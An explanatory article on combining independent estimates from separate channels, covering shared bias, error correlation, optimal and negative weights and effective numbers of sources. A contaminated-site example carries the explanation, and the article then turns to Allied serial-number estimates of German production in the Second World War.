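# Combining independent estimates from separate reporting channels in risk assessment

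## What makes two estimates independent?

Organisations combine independent estimates to judge a quantity that nobody can observe directly. They commission two or more estimates of it, keep the people who produce them apart, and then compare or merge the results. Intelligence services have used the method to judge an enemy's strength, climate scientists use it to project warming, and AI developers and outside testers use it to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. The method is appealing because two parties who work separately seem unlikely to make the same mistake. Whether that is true depends on how they are separated, and people use the word "separately" for several quite different arrangements.

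Suppose a chemical works has closed, and the director of the clean-up must find out how many tonnes of solvent lie under the site before she decides whether to move the neighbours out. She hires two teams. The drilling team takes soil cores and sends them to a laboratory. The records team calculates how much solvent came in and never left, using the factory's old delivery notes. There are too many boxes of notes to read, so the team opens some at random. Each team sends its figure only to the director. The true amount is 100 tonnes, but nobody knows this.

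A *source* is the person, document, instrument or dataset that information originally comes from. Here the sources include the soil, the delivery notes and a retired foreman whom both teams telephone. A *channel* is the route from source to decision-maker, including the people and methods that turn information into an estimate. The director has two channels, but she cannot learn how many sources they rely on by counting their reports.

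Suppose the laboratory lets some solvent evaporate before it weighs the samples, so that if the drilling team repeated the whole job many times, its estimates would average 80 tonnes instead of the true 100. The 20-tonne shortfall is *bias*, the error that remains on average when the same procedure is repeated. Individual estimates would also vary around 80 tonnes, perhaps 83 one time and 76 another, because the drill sometimes hits a rich patch and sometimes a poor one. This variation is *random error*, which changes with each repetition and averages to zero. More drilling reduces the random error but not the bias caused by evaporation.

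With two teams, it also matters how their errors relate. *Error correlation* measures how closely the errors of two estimates move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation is positive if the records team tends to overestimate on the same occasions as the drilling team. *Shared bias* is a bias that pushes both estimates in the same direction. Leaving evaporation aside, suppose both teams start from the same old site plan, which marks one burial pit as a loading bay. The drillers do not drill there, and the records team mistakes the solvent buried there for solvent that left by lorry. The pit holds 25 tonnes, so both teams estimate around 75 tonnes, and averaging their figures does not reduce the shortfall.

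Two estimates can share a bias even when their errors are uncorrelated. If the teams repeated their work a thousand times on this one site, the hidden pit would take 25 tonnes off both figures every time. Because that error is constant, the error correlation across those repetitions could be zero while both estimates were badly wrong. Across a hundred sites, some with faulty plans and some without, the faulty plans would make the teams' errors rise and fall together. Anyone who quotes a correlation therefore has to say what varied. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, make a related criticism of a method that correlates the errors of climate models only after removing each model's bias, which discards one of the main things that make models alike.

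### Independent given the truth

Two good estimates of the same quantity should resemble each other, because both should follow the true value, but their errors should be unrelated. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, call the resemblance the obvious way in which models *should* be dependent.

Annan and Hargreaves turn this into a usable test, which statisticians call conditional independence. Two estimates are independent in the sense that matters here if, once the director knew the true tonnage, the records team's figure would not help her predict the drilling team's. They would fail this test if, for example, a low records figure could be a sign of a faulty plan that would have misled the drillers too.

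Annan and Hargreaves accept an awkward consequence of this test, that "ignorance implies independence". The test depends on what a particular person can predict, so a director who has never heard of the site plan will treat the two figures as independent. Given what she knows, her reasoning will be correct, even though the pit is still there. In practice, then, the task is to find out what the two channels have in common.

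### What two channels can share

They can share original information, a method and its assumptions, incentives, or contact with each other before they report.

The two teams share information if both ask the retired foreman how many drums went into the ground each week. If he remembers wrongly, both estimates will contain his mistake, however carefully the teams work afterwards. Errors in judgement are often correlated because people share information, according to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. In the extreme case, called circular reporting, one report reaches the director by two routes and she counts it twice.

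Giving the teams different documents helps less if the documents are correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a mathematical model of the correlation between judges' opinions. The model includes the number of cues (pieces of evidence), the correlation between them, and how judges distinguish the cues, how they weight them and how consistently they apply them. The correlation between the cues proved central. If one careless clerk filled in both the delivery notes and the tank log, giving one to each team does little to make their estimates independent.

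Teams with entirely different evidence may still rely on the same assumption when they process it. Suppose both teams take the solvent's breakdown rate in soil from the same handbook. The records team uses it to estimate how much of the original deposit remains, and the drilling team uses it to adjust measurements from some older cores to present levels. If the handbook rate is too high, both estimates will be too low, even though the teams share no site data.

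Climate research has the best-documented version of this problem. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading journals back to 1990 and found 118 articles that drew confidence from agreement between models, the large simulations of atmosphere and ocean behind most projections. They found no discussion of how independent the models would have to be for their agreement to justify that confidence. Abramowitz and colleagues describe how research groups borrow ideas, evaluation data and even parts of their code from one another. They also cite Boé (2018), which found that sharing even a single identical component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably closer. Rewriting the code from scratch may not make the models independent, since the underlying algorithms are often linked anyway.

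Some shared methods are harmless. Several climate models might use the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, but Abramowitz and colleagues would not necessarily count that as dependence, because they look for it only where observations leave room for a model to be wrong. Similarly, the director should worry if both teams use the same breakdown rate and nobody has measured it in that kind of soil, but not if they use the same definition of a tonne.

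Incentives can bias two teams in the same direction even if they have never met and share no documents. Suppose the landowner pays both teams and will hire one of them for the next job. Each team makes dozens of small choices, such as which odd reading to drop or when to stop drilling, and a wish to please the client can tilt those choices the same way without either team cheating. If the landowner paid one team and the neighbours' lawyer paid the other, the pressures would be opposed, and the truth would be more likely to lie between the two figures. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a report on checking software whose failure could kill people, treats money as a threat to a checking team's effectiveness for this sort of reason. It also warns that checkers who sit alongside the developers may unconsciously approve the group's faulty decisions.

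Of the kinds of sharing, contact before reporting is the one organisations most often try to prevent, and the evidence on it is the most mixed. Suppose the drillers ring the records team before the deadline, hear "75", and reconsider their own figure of 95. People who learn others' estimates typically move towards the more common values, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes, and if the group was already biased, its estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong answer. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 people on simple estimation tasks and concluded that even mild social influence could undermine the benefit of pooling.

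That result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) contrasts it with an earlier finding by Rowe, Wright and McColl that feedback between rounds, in the form of statistics or arguments, made estimates more accurate than no feedback did. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) partly explain the conflict. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depended on how the first guesses were distributed. When the guesses were spread fairly evenly around a centre, giving some people more influence than others made the group's average less accurate. It made the average more accurate when a few people had guessed wildly high, which is common with numerical questions, because extreme guesses distort a plain average.

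The groups in these experiments answered things like trivia questions and visual puzzles, so it is unclear how far the results apply to two professional teams. Even if the telephone call makes the teams' figures more accurate, the director can no longer treat two close figures as evidence that two separate procedures reached the same result. She can keep that evidence, and most of the benefit of discussion, by collecting both figures in writing before the teams speak.

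### Separate organisations, shared errors

Independence requires more than hiring another department or firm, which is the usual way to seek it. The engineering body IEEE divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, in a definition that NASA's *IV&V Overview* adopts for its software checks. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when. Technical independence, as the National Academies explain it, means that the checkers did not build the system, and that they form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to borrow the developers' tools, they should test those tools too, so that a shared fault does not hide errors in the software. Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget.

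A team can have any one of these without the others. The director's two teams could come from rival firms in different cities and still use the same site plan and handbook and be paid by the same client. Working for separate firms only makes the teams less likely to be in contact, and it may not do even that if their staff trained together or go to the same conferences.

Climate scientists have often used the institution as a proxy for independence, taking one simulation from each modelling centre, but Annan and Hargreaves point out that it is hard to know where to draw the line when different centres may have built on a common core. AI models that grade other systems' answers present a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel supplied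 about as much information as two independent votes. Conversely, two colleagues on the same corridor, one with soil cores and one with aerial photographs, may well be more independent than two firms with the same plan.

### What the second channel is for

How much any of this matters depends on why the director wants a second team.

If she simply wants a better number, she can average the two figures and hope that their random errors partly cancel. The standard argument for averaging, as Almaatouq and colleagues set it out, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and that the estimators are right on average. Some dependence is tolerable, but it reduces the gain. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe a set of dependent sources as worth a smaller number of independent ones (the next section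 gives the arithmetic). The sources also don't have to use different methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a comparison in which people had to assess correlations, found that averaging in more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging in more methods. But the biases have to be small or run in opposite directions. With very few estimates, such as her two, even fully independent ones will quite often fall on the same side of the truth, as *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* notes.

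Perhaps she trusts the drilling team's general approach but fears that they made a mistake somewhere. To catch it, the second channel has to differ from the first at the step where the mistake was made, but it need not be precise. A retired engineer who can only say "somewhere between 50 and 200 tonnes" would add little to an average, but he would see at once that a report of 7.5 tonnes has a misplaced decimal point. He would not find the hidden pit, because 75 tonnes falls inside his range. For that she needs somebody who does not rely on the site plan. Canada's nuclear regulator faced the same issue with reactors and required two independent and diverse shutdown systems. According to guidance that the National Academies discuss in their work on reactor safety, this diversity may be lost if both systems use software to do similar jobs, so the systems should also differ in other respects,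 such as their sensors and timing.

The director may instead have a single report that she wants to confirm. A neighbour tells the drilling team that she saw lorries tipping drums behind the boiler house at night. A second analyst who reviews the neighbour's statement cannot settle whether it is true, and neither can the records team if it also heard the story from the neighbour. The director needs another original source, such as a witness who has not spoken to the neighbour, or a core from behind the boiler house. The precision of the new evidence hardly matters here. It is worth having if it would probably have come out differently had the story been false.

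### Two accurate estimates, or one shared bias?

Suppose the two teams report 74 and 77 tonnes. The site could hold about 75 tonnes, with both teams having done well, or it could hold 100, with both having missed the pit. The director can't tell which from the figures, because they would be the same in either case. If she hires a third team, gives it the same plan and gets back 76, she will probably feel more confident, but she will have learned nothing new about the pit. Annan and Hargreaves remark that running one climate model 30 times gives the same answer 30 times, whether the model is good or bad. Pirtle and colleagues compare this kind of agreement to similar microscopes showing matching views of the same slide, which surprises nobody.

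Accurate estimates will be close to each other, so close agreement is not suspicious in itself. If each team is within 3 tonnes of the truth, their figures can differ by at most 6 tonnes. Some climate researchers have proposed giving less weight to models whose outputs are too similar, but Annan and Hargreaves object that this penalises models that agree because they are all accurate.

If the figures had been 60 and 110, the director would know that at least one team was off by 25 tonnes or more, even without knowing the true amount. Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this respect, since two matching figures could both be wrong by any amount.

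She needs information from outside the figures to tell the two explanations apart. She could try both procedures on a site that somebody later digs up completely, if there is one. Otherwise she has to ask how each team got its number. This is close to what Pirtle and colleagues recommend for climate models, which is to compare the models' causal assumptions as well as their outputs. If she asks both teams which documents they used, both will list the site plan. She still will not know whether the plan is wrong, but she will know that if it is, neither figure can be used to check the other.

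## How much error does a second estimate remove?

How much error a second team removes depends on how biased each team is, how widely its estimates scatter, and how strongly the two teams' errors are correlated. The director will have to guess at all of these, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses matter most.

The true tonnage is T. The drilling team's estimate is x₁ = T + b₁ + e₁, where b₁ is the team's bias and e₁ is its random error. The records team's estimate is x₂ = T + b₂ + e₂. Yaniv (2012) splits a person's estimate into the same three parts. The random errors have correlation ρ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, which measure how widely each team's estimates scatter around that team's own average. All three are defined over repetitions of the whole job on this one site, with both teams questioning their sources afresh each time, so a foreman whose memory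 is better on some days than on others would make ρ positive.

If the director takes the simple average, her error is (b₁ + b₂)/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. To judge the procedure and not one lucky result, she squares this error and averages the square over all the repetitions. Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it makes one error of 20 tonnes count as much as four errors of 10. When she multiplies out the square, the term that mixes biases with random errors averages to zero, because the biases are constant and the random errors average to zero. That leaves the mean squared error:

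MSE = ((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

The left-hand part comes entirely from bias. The right-hand part is the variance of the average, which comes entirely from random error. The square root of their sum is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the error in tonnes.

### Random error

Suppose neither team is biased and σ is 10 tonnes for both, so either team alone has a typical error of 10 tonnes. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula gives (100 + 100)/4 = 50. The typical error is the square root of that, 7.1 tonnes. Adding the second team's estimate removes 29% of the error, even though that team is no more accurate than the first.

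If ρ is 0.6, the last term adds 2 × 0.6 × 10 × 10 = 120 to the numerator. The variance is then 320/4 = 80 and the typical error is 8.9 tonnes, so more than half of the benefit of averaging independent estimates is lost. At ρ = 1 the two teams always make the same random error, so the average is no more accurate than either estimate. A negative correlation would reduce the error more than independence does (to 4.5 tonnes at ρ = −0.6), but shared documents and methods usually make the correlation positive.

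Real gains from combining two methods seem closer to the correlated case. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), an annotated review of more than 200 works, cites a survey by Armstrong of eight forecasting applications. Combining reduced error by 0 to 23.4%, and the average reduction for two methods was 6.6%. If the two methods were unbiased and equally accurate, and Armstrong measured error in the way used here, 6.6% would correspond to a ρ of about 0.75.

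### Bias

If both teams are unknowingly 8 tonnes too low because the site plan doesn't show a small pit, one team alone has a mean squared error of 8² + 10² = 164, a typical error of 12.8 tonnes. Averaging the two teams' estimates, if their random errors are independent, lowers this to 64 + 50 = 114, or 10.7 tonnes. All of that improvement comes from the random part. If the random errors are also correlated at 0.6, the typical error is 12.0 tonnes, so paying for the second team reduces the director's error by only 0.8 tonnes.

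Opposite biases are much less of a problem. Suppose the drillers' estimate is 8 tonnes too low because solvent evaporates in the laboratory, and the records team's is 8 tonnes too high because some deliveries listed in the notes never arrived. The average then has no bias, and with independent random errors its typical error is again 7.1 tonnes. Even with biases of −8 and +4 tonnes, the typical error is 7.3 tonnes.

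Averaging two teams' estimates can reduce error even when one team is biased. If the drillers have no bias and the records team is 8 tonnes high, the average is only 4 tonnes high, and its typical error is 8.1 tonnes, compared with 10 for the drillers alone. The director would do better to ignore the records team only if its bias exceeded about 14 tonnes. This arithmetic supports hiring two teams whose clients want opposite answers, even if she suspects both of slight bias.

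These figures describe the long run. How much averaging helps on a single occasion depends on whether the truth lies between the two estimates, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call *bracketing*. Suppose the site holds 100 tonnes and the teams report 90 and 120. Their errors are 10 and 20, but the average, 105, is off by only 5. If they report 74 and 77, there is no bracketing because both are too low, by 26 and 23. The average, 75.5, is off by 24.5, the same error the director could expect from picking one team's estimate at random.

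When error is measured by its absolute size, averaging is never worse than choosing one estimate by coin toss, and it is better whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll state the general result that if two judges' estimates ever bracket the truth, averaging must outperform the average judge. This holds for any convex penalty, meaning roughly one that grows at least in proportion to the error. However, the average beats the better judge on a given occasion only if the estimates bracket the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the true value is 100, for example, reports of 95 and 125 bracket it, but their average is off by 10, while the 95 is off by only 5.

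Estimates from two unbiased teams with independent errors will fall on opposite sides of the truth about half the time, if each is as likely to be high as low. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 between them reduces that to 30%, and a shared bias of 8 tonnes, with independent random errors, reduces it to 33%. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) write in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that the model forecasts being combined rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome, because forecasters usually build them from overlapping information with similar methods.

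### When averaging hurts

Averaging can also increase the error. Suppose both teams are unbiased and independent, but the delivery notes are so poor that the records team's estimate has a σ of 20 tonnes, against 10 for the drillers'. The average has a variance of (100 + 400)/4 = 125, so its typical error is 11.2 tonnes, compared with 10 for the drillers' estimate alone.

The director can only avoid this loss if she knows which team is better. If she picks one at random, her mean squared error is 250, twice that of the average of the two estimates. Even if she knows, using the better team alone beats averaging only when the difference in quality is fairly large. With independent errors, the weaker team's σ must be more than 1.73 times the stronger team's. Correlation lowers this threshold, to 1.23 times at ρ = 0.6. In a study described in Clemen's review, Bohara, McNown and Batts combined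 forecasts of three macroeconomic variables and found that a combination can do worse than a single forecast, particularly when one forecast is much more precise than the others.

### Better weights

She does not have to choose between averaging the records team in and throwing it out. She can give the drillers' figure a weight w and the records figure the rest, 1 − w. For unbiased teams, the variance of the result is:

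w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so the director takes the derivative with respect to w, sets it to zero and solves for w:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969, in the paper that most forecasters regard as the start of research on combining forecasts. When the errors are independent, each team's weight is proportional to one over its variance. The drillers get a weight of 400/500 = 0.8 and the records team gets 0.2. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 400 = 80, so its typical error is 8.9 tonnes, lower than that of the plain average or the drillers alone.

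The director would also have got 8.9 by averaging in a second team's estimate that was as precise as the first but correlated with it at 0.6. An independent team that is twice as noisy is worth as much to her, which is a good reason not to choose the second team on precision alone.

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that if the two teams are equally precise, the best weights are one half each, whatever the correlation. The formula also assumes that the director has removed any bias she knows about. If she knows the laboratory loses 20 tonnes, she should add 20 tonnes back before weighting the estimates.

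### Why a weight can be negative

The numerator of the records team's weight, 1 − w*, is σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂. The weight is negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here because σ₁ is 10 for the drillers and σ₂ is 20 for the records team. This can happen even when the records team's estimate is honest.

Suppose the records team copied the drillers' figure and added unrelated errors of its own, large enough to bring its σ to 20. Its correlation with the drillers, ρ, would then be exactly 0.5. The records team's report would contain only the drillers' information plus noise, so its correct weight would be zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) use the same case in *Too similar to combine?*, a study of negative weights, to show when a forecast should be ignored.

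The correlation can be higher than that only if the records team magnifies an error that the drillers also make. Suppose both use the foreman's weekly drum count, the drillers only for one corner that their rig could not reach and the records team for its whole total. When he exaggerates, both figures are too high, the records figure more so. The director cannot see either error, but she can see the gap between the reports. A records figure well above the drillers' is now a sign that the drillers' figure is too high as well, so she should move her estimate away from the records figure, to a value below both.

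Suppose the drillers report 110 tonnes and the records team, whose typical error is twice as large, reports 120. If their errors are independent, the best combined figure is 112. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it is 110, the same as the drillers' estimate. At ρ = 0.8, the drillers' estimate gets a weight of 1.33 and the records team's gets −0.33, so the combined figure is 106.7. At ρ = 1, the records team's error is always exactly twice the drillers', so the 10-tonne gap between the reports equals the drillers' error and the true amount must be 100.

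With these weights, stronger correlation can reduce the variance. The variance is 80 at ρ = 0.8, the same as with independent errors, and 54 at ρ = 0.9. The records team is least useful at ρ = 0.5, where it contributes nothing.

Few people use negative weights. According to Clemen's review, Bates and Granger themselves argued that such weights were anomalous, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that most studies still require weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. Radchenko and colleagues think this is too strict. They agree that raising negative weights to zero often helps, because estimated weights are so unstable when forecasts are highly correlated, but they consider zero an arbitrary cut-off. Using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they tested a cut-off chosen to suit the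 data. Compared with equal weights, it improved forecasts by more than 10% for inflation, by up to 20% for GDP growth and by more than 20% for unemployment. The survey has a long record of past errors from which to choose a cut-off, whereas the director has only two reports on one site.

### Weights from a poorly known correlation

Suppose she believes that ρ is 0.9 when it is 0.5. The formula gives weights of 1.57 and −0.57, and she expects a typical error of 7.4 tonnes. Her actual typical error will be 14.1 tonnes, which is worse than using the drillers' estimate alone and slightly worse than a plain average (13.2). If she had assumed that the teams were independent and used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, her typical error would have been 10.6. Here, assuming too little correlation increases her typical error by about half a tonne, compared with four tonnes for assuming too much.

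The weights are most sensitive to estimation error when the two teams' errors are highly correlated and almost equal in size. With σ₁ = 10, σ₂ = 11 and ρ = 0.95, the drillers' weight is 1.375. If the two σ values are swapped, it is −0.375. Telling 10 from 11 would take a great many past cases. The correlation is also hard to estimate. If the true value is 0.5 and the director has both teams' errors from twenty comparable sites, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

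*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, calculates how much precision this uncertainty removes. The best weighted combination is never less precise than the better of the two estimates if the variances and the correlation are known, but it can be if people have to estimate the weights from data. In the simplest case, where the errors in the weight are unrelated to the errors in the current estimates, the variance of the combination rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two estimates. For the independent teams with σ of 10 and 20, the variance of the gap is 500. If the director's estimate of w has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the combination rises by 0.04 × 500 = 20, from the best possible 80 to 100, which is no better than the drillers alone. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the variance rises to 125,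 which is no better than the plain average.

This explains much of the forecast combination puzzle, in which simple averages repeatedly do as well as, or better than, weights that should be superior. Wang and colleagues describe the literature as unanimous that simple combinations are hard to beat. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple schemes that ignore correlations often do better than attempts to estimate the best weights. A simulation by Bunn and Topping, included in Clemen's review, gives a rough idea of when this happens. With fewer than 30 past observations, positive correlation and roughly equal variances, assuming independent errors produced better forecasts than using the estimated correlation. The choice of weights may also matter less than the effort spent on it suggests, since *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of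 weights must be surprisingly different before the forecasts differ meaningfully.

These studies mostly cover economic and business forecasts, where there are many past errors to learn from. An organisation judging a hidden danger usually has far fewer, so the argument against elaborate weights is stronger there. Equal weights are a sensible default unless the second estimate is clearly noisier than the first by a factor of two or more. In that case, rough weights such as 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second will capture most of the gain.

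### More than two estimates

If two teams are good, the director may wonder about ten. Suppose there are n unbiased teams, each with the same σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n², which simplifies to:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The right-hand term shrinks as she hires more teams, but the left-hand term, ρσ², does not depend on n, so the variance cannot fall below it. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, that limit is a variance of 60, or a typical error of 7.7 tonnes. Two independent teams have a typical error of 7.1 tonnes, which is lower than any number of teams correlated at 0.6 can reach.

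The same result can be put as an *effective number of estimates*, the number of fully independent teams that would be as precise as the n she has. Independent teams have a variance of σ²/n, so she sets σ² divided by the effective number equal to the expression above and solves:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is. The table gives the typical error in tonnes for σ = 10, with the effective number in brackets.

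| Teams | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 (2) | 7.4 (1.8) | 8.1 (1.5) | 8.9 (1.25) |
| 5 | 4.5 (5) | 5.3 (3.6) | 6.6 (2.3) | 8.2 (1.5) |
| 10 | 3.2 (10) | 4.4 (5.3) | 6.1 (2.7) | 8.0 (1.6) |
| 100 | 1.0 (100) | 3.3 (9.2) | 5.5 (3.3) | 7.8 (1.7) |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 (10) | 5.5 (3.3) | 7.7 (1.7) |

A correlation of 0.1 adds little error when the director combines estimates from two teams, so she could easily overlook it. With a hundred teams, it more than triples the error, so independence matters more as she combines more estimates. By this formula, the nine language-model judges that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes would have an average correlation of around 0.44.

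The effective number takes no account of bias. A shared 8-tonne shortfall would add its square, 64, to every variance behind the table.

Weighting teams with different spreads and correlations requires a more general formula. Wang and colleagues give the weights as w = Σ⁻¹1/(1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the table of all the teams' error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. With two teams, this formula gives the Bates and Granger weights. With ten teams, Σ contains 55 separate quantities to estimate.

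The effective number comes from Clemen and Winkler. According to Broomell and Budescu, they calculated how uncertain a decision-maker remains after consulting several equally correlated experts, then found how many independent experts would leave her equally uncertain. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on normally distributed errors, which they thought a reasonable approximation to many practical cases, and showed that dependence puts an upper bound on the precision of the whole set. They called these bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later note in the same journal, still described the result as surprising and set out to explain it intuitively.

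Clemen and Winkler also studied the value of the information, as distinct from its precision. A report is valuable to the director only if it might change what she does, and she should never pay more than it would be worth to know the true tonnage exactly. With independent unbiased teams, she could get as close to that value as she liked by hiring more of them. With dependent teams, they found that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly, and the total can level off well below the value of perfect information. At ρ = 0.6, adding a third team reduces her typical error from 8.9 tonnes to 8.6. Replacing the second team with an independent one of the same quality instead would reduce it to 7.1.

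### Sensitivity and overlap

The director also needs to know how far to trust the combined figure. That depends heavily on ρ, even when the figure itself does not. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) built a model that merges several experts' probability distributions while allowing for dependence between their errors. He found the merged distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

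Correlation between the teams' errors can change a decision. Suppose estimates from two equally good teams average 107 tonnes, and the director must move the neighbours out if there is more than a 5% chance that the site holds over 120 tonnes. She has no other information, and the errors follow a bell curve. If she treats the teams as independent, the standard deviation of her estimate is 7.1 tonnes and the chance is about 3%, so the neighbours stay. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, the same reports give a standard deviation of 8.9 tonnes and a chance of about 7%, so the neighbours have to leave.

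Sometimes she can work out ρ from what the teams share instead of guessing it. Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, posed the problem of people who share some observations but cannot identify which ones. Clemen (1987), under the same title, studied a decision-maker who believes that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. He worked through cases with normally distributed and yes-or-no quantities, and reported some surprising effects on what the decision-maker should conclude.

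Suppose two drilling firms each average the results from 20 soil cores, 10 of which are the same, and each average has a typical error (σ) of 10 tonnes. If the cores are otherwise independent and equally informative, the correlation between the two averages is the shared fraction, 10/20 = 0.5. A director who does not know about the overlap thinks she has 40 cores and a typical error of 7.1 tonnes. In fact there are only 30 different cores, and her simple average has a typical error of 8.7 tonnes because it counts the shared ones twice. If she obtained the core-by-core results and counted each core once, she could reduce the error to 8.2 tonnes. She cannot do this from the two averages alone, because she needs to know which cores the firms shared and what was in them.

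## What happened when wartime services compared two estimates?

During the Second World War, Allied intelligence twice had two very different estimates of German strength. A small American team used serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate tank output at about a sixth of the accepted figure. Two British ministries' estimates of German aircraft differed by a factor of about two, and Churchill asked a judge to find out why. Postwar evidence shows roughly who was right in each case.

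### Tank estimates before the serial numbers

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes two conventional ways of estimating German arms production. Analysts could project prewar output forward, using British or American experience as a guide to how an industry grows in wartime. Or they could start from the German *order of battle*, the list of units an army has in the field, and apply standard tables of the equipment such units need. Both methods left so many quantities unknown that analysts could get an answer only by making rigid or unrealistic assumptions.

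Reports about individual factories might have corrected these totals. Secret sources and prisoners supplied plenty of reports, but these contradicted each other so badly that an analyst could find support for any output figure at any plant. He had no way to pick out the accurate reports, so he settled on whatever figure seemed reasonable. Ruggles and Brodie complain that this made the evidence fit what analysts already believed. After the quick German victories in Poland and France, which Nazi propaganda had exploited, analysts believed that German industry was enormous.

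More analysts would not have fixed this, because anyone with the same belief would have picked similar reports. The official tank figures of August 1942 were the combined view of the British and American agencies, and they were at least four times too high.

### Reading the tyres

The alternative began with about 2,000 German tyres, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps captured in North Africa. British experts had recorded the markings, mainly to find out who had made the tyres, but were too short of staff to go further. In early 1943 a few Americans at the Economic Warfare Division of the US embassy in London took over the sample. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for its date of manufacture.

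The code was meant to hide a tyre's age from customers, so it was fairly easy to break. The analysts assumed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year, so the month letter should have twelve variants. If a firm numbered its tyres in one rising series, the analysts could sort a year's tyres by serial number to find the order of the month letters. Some firms had taken these letters from words. Dunlop's, from January to December, spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards.

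Continental, the largest firm, took longer to decode. The twelve letters it used for the months were those of Braunschweig, where it had its central offices. If the analysts read the letters in the order of the name, forwards or backwards, each month's serial numbers fell into a separate, scattered band. If they put the serial numbers in order instead, the letters formed an anagram, which seemed too obscure for an everyday dating code. Data from more tyres eventually showed that the gaps between one month's numbers and the next varied no more than the gaps within a month, so the numbers formed a single series and the anagram was correct.

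The analysts could work out how fast a firm was producing tyres from their dates and serial numbers. If a firm's serial numbers reached 40,000 at the end of March and 52,000 at the end of April, it made about 12,000 tyres in April. Using about 1,400 tyres, the analysts calculated monthly output for nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943 for five firms that together made over 70% of German tyres.

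Production was harder to estimate for four smaller firms, which together made 20% of output. The analysts estimated it from each firm's share of the captured tyres, which only works if the sample resembles what Germany was making. At first, aircraft tyres were almost 60% of the sample but only about 15% of output, because so many of the captured tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain. A firm that made a tenth of all truck tyres and no aircraft tyres would have 8.5% of total output but only 4% of the sample.

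Only three firms made aircraft tyres, so the analysts separated these from the other kind and then used the large firms to test whether the sample was representative. They had already estimated those firms' output from serial numbers, a method that does not depend much on how many of a firm's tyres were found. Each large firm's share of the sample matched its share of output. The test would have failed if the Allies had been capturing mostly one firm's tyres, because that firm's share of the sample would have been too high while its serial numbers stayed the same.

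The analysts also recalculated the output for well-covered months using random fractions of the tyres, and the results were stable. This showed that the random error was small, but it could not reveal a bias, because every fraction came from the same sample and relied on the same reading of the codes.

Allied analysts issued their first report in October 1943. By July 1944 they had more than 11,000 tyres, and estimated that Germany had made 175,500 a month in early 1943. German records give an average of 186,100 a month for all of 1943. Allied agencies using other methods had estimated between 900,000 and 1,200,000 a month.

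### Tank numbers with gaps

The team then turned to tanks and collected about 1,200 chassis numbers. Most came from captured paperwork, such as tank log books, lists of a unit's vehicles, repair-depot records and spare-parts catalogues.

These numbers were more complicated than those on the tyres. Each type of tank had its own series, and some central authority had allotted bands within the series to different manufacturers, who did not always use every number. Different models of the same type never shared a block of a hundred numbers, which made it easier to list the right spare parts. A factory that changed models partway through a block therefore skipped the rest. Anyone who treated the numbers as continuous would have overestimated the number of tanks.

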